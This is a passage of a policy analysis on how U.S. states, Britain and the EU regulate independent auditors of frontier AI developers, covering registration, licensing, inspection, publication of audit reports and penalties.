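The Illinois Act sets few requirements for auditors. James and Chase Malackowski, who run an AI assurance company, list them in The Korea Times. An auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards, share no financial interest with the developer, and have demonstrated competence, including experience with people who understand frontier model safety. The Act creates no licence, register or disciplinary board, so each developer will judge for itself whether its auditor is competent.

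The Malackowskis point out that measurement and professions usually developed before markets relied on them. In 1894, when electrical fires were destroying buildings, an insurance investigator in Chicago opened a laboratory, later Underwriters Laboratories, to test electrical products. New York began licensing public accountants in 1896, almost four decades before federal law required companies selling shares to the public to have their accounts audited. Illinois has allowed 18 months for AI auditing to develop before audits are required.

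Large accounting firms already know how to compare an organisation with a written framework, document their evidence and sign a conclusion. They can hire AI specialists, but would still have to work out how to use the specialists' judgements in an audit. Their record on Europe's platform audits is not encouraging, since several firms gave no assurance on how algorithms worked.

Model evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research have the technical knowledge but little experience checking whether companies have complied with a law. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits, with no settled source of funding. The Malackowskis add that many have research relationships with developers. The Act bans financial interests, and a research partnership need not involve money, so the Malackowskis go too far in claiming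 that the Act forbids these relationships. It is less clear whether the ban covers free use of a developer's models, which the investigators of the Hugging Face incident accepted from OpenAI.

Standards bodies can write methods, but they do not examine companies or sign conclusions about them.

The most likely arrangement for 2028 is a joint team in which an accounting firm leads the audit and hires evaluators for the technical parts. Financial auditors already use actuaries this way to check pension costs. The lead auditor would still need to know enough to notice when a specialist's answer did not support the audit's conclusion.

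### California's register of AI auditors

California has started to regulate auditors without requiring any AI developer to hire one. Governor Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026.

The first creates a compulsory register. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law.

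To register, an auditor supplies contact details, any certificates it holds, a description of its services of up to 500 words, and a standard operating procedure that names the standards it uses. It does not have to pass an examination or have a minimum amount of experience. The law requires an auditor to assign competent people to each audit, but the agency does not have to check this in advance.

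The rules on independence are more demanding:

- An auditor may not audit a company if it has an interest or relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count.
- It may not evaluate a system or control that it materially helped to design or run.
- Nobody working on the audit may seek or accept a job with the company while the audit lasts.
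- The auditor may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit. Legislators dropped that rule, so an auditor can start negotiating for a job there the day after signing the report.

Each audit report must describe anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in evidence or access. This would help readers in a dispute like the one between Apollo and OpenAI if they could see the report, but the auditor gives it to the company, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it.

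The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence and reporting rules if they follow their profession's standards. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it must refer the case to the California Board of Accountancy, which has no track record of judging AI audits.

AB 1405 does not provide for routine inspections. The agency may investigate after someone reports misconduct, and can then remove an auditor from the register. New York City also relied mainly on complaints to enforce its law on hiring tools, and found very little. Complaints may be even rarer under AB 1405, because few outsiders will see an audit and a developer is unlikely to complain that its auditor was too lenient. The best source of complaints may be the auditor's own staff, whom the bill protects if they report violations.

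Like BSA, the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the state was acting before standards were ready. Its representative Laura Bennett warned that the register would "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal. A register at least shows who is selling audits and what methods they say they use. But customers may mistake a registration number for official approval, so the agency must publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement.

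### Voluntary status and its value in court

The second law, SB 813, lets an auditor apply for a higher status as an independent verification organization (IVO). Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant can assess AI risks, employs people with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. An IVO can accept market-rate fees from those companies, but the fees cannot depend on the result.

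The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. These must account for failings such as false statements, conflicts of interest, poor record-keeping and cybersecurity lapses. Each IVO must report every year on its methods and relevant changes in its funding. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls the framework voluntary, and under SB 813, no developer has to hire an IVO.

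A developer might still want an audit because it could help in a lawsuit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system under a standard identified through SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A law firm's summary in Mondaq describes the meaning as unclear but suggests courts might treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

The clause refers to whether an audit took place, not to its result. A judge who gave a company credit just for being audited would repeat the mistake that Edelman and colleagues found in discrimination cases, where judges accepted policies without asking whether they worked. The injured person's lawyer would presumably ask to see the report, and if it listed a serious fault that the company never repaired, it could damage the company's defence.

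### What the executive order changed

On 18 September, Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26 to speed up both laws. Published accounts agree that the agency must publish the IVO criteria by 1 May 2027, eight months before the deadline in SB 813, but they disagree about the date for the register. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) gives 1 December 2027, while Mondaq gives May in one passage and December in another. December fits better with Newsom's statement, quoted in The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework*, that the order brought forward oversight of AI auditors "by a full year".

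The ban on unregistered auditors should still begin on 1 January 2029, because a governor can tell an agency to work faster but cannot change a statute. The ban also appears to cover only audits under California law. The first Illinois auditors may therefore not be on any state's register. Illinois could reduce this problem by using California's IVO criteria as guidance on what "demonstrated competence" means. Those criteria are due eight months before Illinois's audit duty begins.

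### The November recommendations

The order also asked for advice on stronger laws. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. The Government Operations Agency wrote it in consultation with the state's emergency office and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes a report proposing that the state set baseline standards and that developers undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) would turn the state's standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings.

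CalMatters reports that the state could revoke the licence of an independent verification organisation (IVO) that lost its independence or technical expertise. The recommendation on assigning auditors is only that California consider having officials do it. Another proposal would add a surcharge to the fees developers pay auditors and spend the money on CalCompute, a public computing service. The surcharge would make audits more expensive but would not fund inspections of the auditors.

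| | AB 1405 (enacted) | SB 813 (enacted) | November report (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers have an audit? | No | No | Yes, on a continuing basis |
| Who must take part? | Everyone who sells covered audits | Auditors that want IVO status | Auditors that verify frontier developers |
| Test for entry | Submit information | Meet the agency's criteria | Obtain a state licence |
| Check on later work | Investigation after a complaint | Annual report from the IVO | Regulators receive the full findings |
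| Harshest penalty for the auditor | Removal from the register and referral to prosecutors | Loss of IVO status | Loss of the licence |

The proposals require legislation, and legislators return to Sacramento on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but licensing may take longer.

### Enron and the end of self-regulation

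The United States left most oversight of auditors to their own profession until after Enron, an energy company that had hidden large debts from investors, went bankrupt in December 2001.

Enron's auditor was Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. In 2000, Enron paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Andersen's staff destroyed Enron documents as regulators began to investigate, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and stopped auditing.

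Large accounting firms had been reviewing one another's quality controls. Deloitte gave Andersen's controls a favourable report around the time Enron collapsed. Each reviewer had a reason to be lenient, because it knew another large firm would soon review it.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act replaced this arrangement for auditors of listed companies with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which writes audit standards, registers audit firms, inspects their work and disciplines them. The board's money comes mainly from fees on listed companies and brokers, so audit firms cannot threaten to withdraw its funding.

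The Board inspects a firm every year if it audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least once every three years if it audits fewer. Inspectors choose some audits because they look risky and others at random. They concentrate on the difficult parts, read the auditor's working papers and question the people who did the work. They check whether the auditor had gathered enough evidence to sign the opinion, but do not redo the whole audit. The Board publishes the deficiencies it finds in individual audits, without naming the clients. It keeps criticisms of a firm's wider quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months.

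### Did inspection improve audits?

In 2023, the Board's inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence in 46% of the audits they reviewed. The figure fell to 39% in 2024. For the four largest US firms, it fell from 26% to 20%. Inspectors look for risky audits, so these rates do not apply to all audits. A deficient audit also does not mean that the company's accounts were wrong. Still, inspectors were finding many deficient audits more than 20 years after the reform.

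Some countries refused to let the Board inspect auditors, so Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) could test the effect of inspection by comparing auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Those the Board could inspect were more likely to report weak controls and to warn that a company might fail, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, so this does not prove that inspection caused the differences.

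Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) compared companies whose auditors the Board began inspecting at different times. Investors reacted more strongly to a company's profit announcements after inspections of its auditor had begun, which suggests that they trusted the figures more. Together, these studies are fairly good evidence that inspection helped. They don't show that inspection found most bad audits, and Rice and Weber's study of undisclosed control weaknesses suggests that it didn't.

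Two scandals show where inspection can fail. Between 2015 and 2017, senior staff at KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the Board planned to inspect, with help from former Board staff, and used them to improve the files for those audits. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined KPMG $50 million in 2019. In 2024, the Commission shut down BF Borgers, a small firm with a very large number of clients, for sham audits that affected more than 1,500 filings. Its staff had copied working papers from earlier years and changed the dates, all while the firm was registered with the Board.

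The Board is politically vulnerable. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished it and moved its work to the Commission. The provision failed under the Senate's rules, but the Board's chair resigned that July at the Commission's request. The Commission has since appointed a mostly new board and approved a smaller budget for 2026.

### A similar body for AI auditors

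In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Deborah Raji and colleagues proposed an audit oversight board for AI that could accredit auditors and supervise their work. The FRONTIER Act and California's November report would give government officials some of the same powers through licensing. The standards board that Manheim and colleagues proposed would instead mainly keep methods up to date, although one organisation could do both jobs.

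An inspector of AI auditors could work much as the accounting Board does. Suppose an auditor concludes that a developer ran every required test before a release. The inspector would ask how the auditor knew that its list of releases was complete, look for evidence that the auditor had compared the tested model with the released one, and question the specialist who judged the tests. If the auditor relied on a manager's assurance, the inspector would report a deficiency even if the developer had run every test.

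Inspectors could check every audit because there would be few of them. Ten inspectors, at an assumed $400,000 each, would cost $4 million a year. Divided among five developers, that is $800,000 each, or 0.16% of annual revenue for a developer at the Illinois threshold.

Recruiting inspectors would be harder than funding them, because they would need much the same skills as the auditors. Judging the auditors' work would also be harder than in accounting, where the rules are far more detailed. Inspectors could start by checking the quality of the evidence and leave disputes about acceptable risk until there are better criteria. They would also see confidential information about every developer, so the inspection body would need very good security.

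### Strict licences and open entry

The case for strict licensing is that readers cannot tell a careful audit from a careless one. If anyone can enter the market, some firms will offer a quick, cheap pass, and careful firms will lose work to them. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) found a similar pattern in credit ratings. As the agency Fitch gained market share, the two established agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting defaults.

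A licence doesn't make an auditor honest. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, points out that credit rating agencies also had government certification before the 2008 financial crisis. Penalties have often been small. Scholl cites a fine of $745,000 for the accountants of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. Governments have also been reluctant to put another large accounting firm out of business because so few remain. A state with only three licensed AI auditors would face the same difficulty, because if it revoked one licence, the other two might not be able to do all the work.

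Strict entry rules could easily cause that shortage. If California required ten years of audit experience or expensive liability insurance, it would admit the large accounting firms but exclude a 20-person group of biosecurity specialists. The licensed firms might then know less about the most serious dangers than the excluded groups.

Evidence from accounting suggests that inspection can remove weak firms without such high barriers. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing listed companies after Sarbanes-Oxley. The firms that left had generally done worse work than those that stayed, and their clients' new auditors were more willing to warn that a company might fail. Some good small firms probably also left because of the cost.

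A state could make AI auditing licences fairly easy to get and inspect new auditors early. It could license only the organisation that signs the conclusion, and let that organisation hire unlicensed specialists for particular tests. A new auditor could start with a provisional licence that lasts until inspectors have reviewed its first audit in full. The state would need to be able to suspend a licence within weeks, because an auditor with one or two clients could do most of its damage in a single year.

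### Britain's plan for a profession

The UK government is trying to build the auditing profession before it makes audits compulsory. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in September 2025, covers AI assurance in general, including bias and performance checks on ordinary business systems. The government had estimated that 524 companies in Britain already sold such services.

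The roadmap considers three ways to raise quality. A professional body could certify or register individual practitioners, an outside body could certify assurance methods, or the national accreditation service could accredit whole firms. The government prefers to start with individuals, because the standards needed to judge methods and firms are not mature enough.

It plans to form a consortium of professional bodies, companies and others to write a voluntary code of ethics. The consortium would then set out the skills practitioners need and work towards a voluntary certification or registration scheme. It would also describe what information assurance providers need from the companies they assess. A separate £11 million fund is meant to support new assurance techniques.

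A voluntary code gives practitioners time to disagree about methods before a regulator sets them, and small specialist firms can keep working in the meantime. But neither auditors who sell easy passes nor clients who want them have any reason to support the code. It starts to matter when someone with power over the client demands it. Illinois could do this by accepting a recognised certificate as one way for the lead auditor to show competence, although no such certificate yet covers catastrophic risk from frontier models.

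## Publication, repair and penalties after the audit

Only the developer can fix a serious fault that an auditor finds. Whether it does so may depend on who learns of the finding and the consequences of ignoring it.

### The first 30 days in Illinois

Under the Act passed by the Illinois General Assembly, the developer must publish a "high-level summary" and a redacted copy of the signed audit report on its website within 30 days of receiving the report. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Because the deadline depends on when the developer receives the signed report, a long argument over a draft would postpone publication.

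The auditor does not have to write or approve the summary. A developer could open it by saying that it "substantially complied" and mention a skipped weapons test only in the last line. The Act's ban on misleading statements limits this, and readers can compare the summary with whatever parts of the report remain public.

The developer also decides what to redact. It may remove text where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows, but it doesn't need prior approval. The following year's auditor can read the original and report an unjustified redaction, but by then the public may have gone a year without the text.

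Officials can ask for access to the report, but under the Act their access is also "with redactions". Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports that officials hold from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to have some, but the Act does not explain how they would get them. The attorney general could probably demand the full report during a lawsuit, but might need the redacted passages to know that a lawsuit was justified. Illinois could fix this by giving officials the full report in confidence and allowing redactions only in the public copy.

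A British parliamentary committee is having a similar argument with Anthropic over METR's November report on how far AI is speeding up the company's research. The committee asked for the unredacted version. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused in a letter of 4 December, saying that the details could help other developers, which was the reason Anthropic had already given for the redactions. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that a reason not to publish something does not rule out sharing it in confidence, and asked for the report by 11 December. Byrne is right that publishing and sharing in confidence are different, although each additional reader makes a leak more likely.

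### The dispute over editorial control

The Illinois Act lists what an auditor's report must contain. No such law covers embedded evaluators, so their freedom to publish depends on what they can negotiate.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications, Reuters reported on 13 October, citing two people familiar with the negotiations. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. One measure under discussion was having company employees watch the evaluators work.

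Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Neither reply flatly contradicts Reuters. Its sources also said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed by 8 October.

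Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some safety information is too sensitive to publish, so evaluators should see it and share their evidence and reasoned conclusions instead. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the company is creating three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, and those in the third also have employee-like access. Anthropic can require redactions in the upper two tiers, but evaluators may publicly question them without revealing the redacted text.

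METR is in the third tier and SecureBio is in the first. Readers should treat first-tier reports more cautiously, because they will see only the ones Anthropic approved and may never learn whether it blocked others.

OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo Research, quoted by thezvi, lets OpenAI request redactions of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The rule on interviews is stricter. If an employee tells Apollo that colleagues skipped a test, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to describe such limits "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential to the deal.

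### Conclusions that rest on undisclosed facts

Shlegeris uses the term "evidence-laundering" for reports whose conclusions depend on facts they leave out, but does not mean it as a criticism and plans to find a better term. An evaluator who writes that "based on private facts, things look ok" is evidence-laundering, because readers have to trust the evaluator's judgement. Writing "we attacked the filter 200 times and got through four times" does not count, because readers have to trust only the numbers.

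That is a lot to ask when experts could disagree about what the evidence means. METR acknowledged that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from its November report had several plausible interpretations.

A favourable report is stronger evidence of safety if the evaluator would have published any problems it found. Suppose readers think there is a 30% chance that a developer's safeguards have a serious flaw, and that sound safeguards always get a favourable report. If flawed safeguards get a favourable report only 10% of the time, such a report lowers readers' estimate of the chance of a flaw to about 4% (0.03 ÷ 0.73). If the company can suppress bad news, so that flawed safeguards get a favourable report 60% of the time, the estimate falls only to about 20% (0.18 ÷ 0.88).

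Readers have more reason to accept an evaluator's conclusion if the evaluator was free to publish the opposite one. They also need to know whether the conclusion depends on evidence missing from the published report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* opens by stating that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. It would be better still if a second expert saw the same evidence and agreed.

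An evaluator needs the private version of a risk report to judge how well the public version describes the findings, as Anthropic's August report shows. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version described AI as speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. Using a figure available only in the private version, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

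Evaluators also have to decide how to score a company that withholds information. Suppose an assessor marks security out of ten and gives any silent company a best guess of five. A company that deserves three then gains two points by staying silent. Giving silent companies zero removes that advantage, but zero is probably wrong, and employees who know how good their company's security is may stop taking the assessor seriously. Shlegeris says this happened to AI Lab Watch, a project that rates AI developers, when it initially gave Google a poor security rating because the company had disclosed little. Some Google DeepMind staff found the ratings less credible after that. Shlegeris still thinks it may be worth persuading readers to accept scores that assume the worst.

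An assessor could publish two scores, one for what the company has demonstrated and one for the assessor's best estimate, given as a range. A company that discloses nothing might get zero for the first and "three to seven" for the second. A regulator could base permissions on the first score and use the second to judge how worried to be.

### Who has to repair the fault

The Illinois auditor must include any recommendations for improving how the developer ensures compliance, but no provision requires the developer to carry them out or reply to them.

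If a recommendation concerns a duty the developer has breached, the developer still has to meet that duty. But if the auditor recommends that the safety chief stop reporting to the head of sales, and the developer's framework allows the current arrangement, the developer can publish the recommendation without acting on it.

The same Act has stricter follow-up rules for complaints from safety staff. When an employee complains through a large developer's anonymous channel, the developer must update them monthly on the investigation and any action taken. It must also share complaints and responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly. Legislators could have required similar updates on audit findings.

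Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that receives anything less than a fully positive audit has one month to adopt an "audit implementation report". For each recommendation, the platform must say how it will comply, or explain why it won't and what it will do instead. It later publishes this report along with the audit. A platform can still make promises it doesn't intend to keep, but they are specific enough for the next auditor to check.

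Evaluators sometimes arrange follow-up voluntarily. After criticising Anthropic's February report on automated research, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one that covered the corrections it expected, with an appendix on the differences between the two. METR promised another update if Anthropic's final text changed METR's opinion. This kind of follow-up can correct a report, but repairing a safeguard requires a new test.

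Illinois could ask auditors to list the previous year's recommendations and state which ones the developer has carried out. A year is too long to wait before checking on a serious fault, so the law could require the auditor to re-examine it within, say, 90 days. This would cost much less than a second full audit.

### Fines and the power to stop a release

A developer that breaks the Illinois Act faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue to collect these fines. For a developer at the Act's $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum fines are 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, they are 0.005% and 0.015%. New York has the same maximums, while California's is $1 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier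 AI* (2026).

Suppose a developer expects a new model to earn $2 million a day, and finishing a required test would delay its release by ten days. The delay would cost $20 million, so skipping the test would save the developer $19 million even if it were certain to receive the maximum first fine of $1 million. Bad publicity, lost customers and lawsuits under other laws may deter the developer more than the fine does.

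The Act's penalties also have gaps. Its list of finable violations includes failing to have an audit but not refusing the auditor access. The attorney general could argue that an audit without access is not the audit the Act requires, but a court might disagree. The only daily fine is $1,000 for failing to file the annual disclosure statement or to correct false information in it. That statement covers matters such as the developer's addresses and owners. A daily fine would be more useful when a developer misses a deadline to repair a dangerous fault.

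| Consequence | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public response to each recommendation | EU Digital Services Act, within one month | A good explanation can replace a repair |
| Fine with a fixed maximum | Illinois, up to $3 million for a repeat violation | Too small to matter much to the largest companies |
| Fine linked to revenue | EU AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Gives companies a stronger reason to hide faults |
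| Order to restrict or withdraw a model | EU AI Act; temporary suspension under the proposed FRONTIER Act | Disrupts customers, so officials may hesitate to use it |

For the company with $20 billion in revenue, the EU maximum would be $600 million, or 200 times the highest Illinois fine for a single violation.

The Act does not let Illinois officials block a release because of an audit finding. Amodei has argued that the federal government should have such a power. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to protect its dominance. A government could reduce the risk of the rules having that effect by applying the same published test to every developer and lifting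 an order blocking a release as soon as the repaired model passes.

Officials can stop a dangerous model only if they hear about it in time. The FRONTIER Act would require its licensed verifiers to report an imminent danger, but the Illinois Act gives auditors no such duty and lets developers impose confidentiality requirements on them. The Illinois Act's whistleblower protections cover a developer's employees but apparently not outside auditors. An auditor who discovered an urgent danger might therefore be unsure whether they could legally warn the state. Illinois should make clear that no confidentiality agreement can prevent such a warning.

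### Penalties and candour

Higher fines would make it more expensive to break the rules, but also more expensive to admit a violation. Suppose a developer discovers that it skipped a test, and there is a 20% chance that anyone else will find out. If the fine is $1 million either way, confessing costs $1 million and staying silent has an expected cost of only $200,000. If the state cuts the fine for a prompt confession to $100,000, confessing becomes cheaper than staying silent. The Illinois Act ties fines to the severity of the violation but does not guarantee a reduction for developers that report themselves.

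The US Environmental Protection Agency has offered such a reduction since 1995. Under its Audit Policy, a company that finds a violation through its own systematic checks can avoid the punitive part of the fine. It must normally report the violation within 21 days and correct it within 60. The agency can still take back any money the company saved by breaking the law, and violations that cause serious harm do not qualify.

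Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2008) matched disclosures under this policy with records of how regulators had treated the facilities. Facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Leniency seems to work best when companies also expect regulators to be watching them. Toffel and Short (2011) found that facilities that reported violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance. These studies were observational, so the companies that came forward may already have been trying harder than others to comply.

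Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico (2004) compared violations that companies disclosed under the US Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy with those the agency found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically minor and more often concerned reporting. AI developers might likewise disclose a late document but not a failed safeguard.

The agency's policy gives no penalty discount for violations found through monitoring that the law already requires. If Illinois copied this rule, a developer would get a discount for a fault it found and reported itself, but not for one found by its compulsory auditor, so it would have a reason to search for problems before the audit. Lying to the auditor should carry a much larger fine than the original fault, because otherwise a developer loses little by trying to hide the fault.

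In the 1990s, many US states gave companies an audit privilege, which let them keep their own environmental audits out of court. The privilege was meant to encourage staff to write frankly, but it could also hide evidence from people the company had harmed. California's SB 813 may give audited companies credit in lawsuits, which could reward a weak audit. Courts could base that credit on what the company did after the audit, such as repairing the most serious faults by the deadline and having the auditor confirm that the repairs worked.
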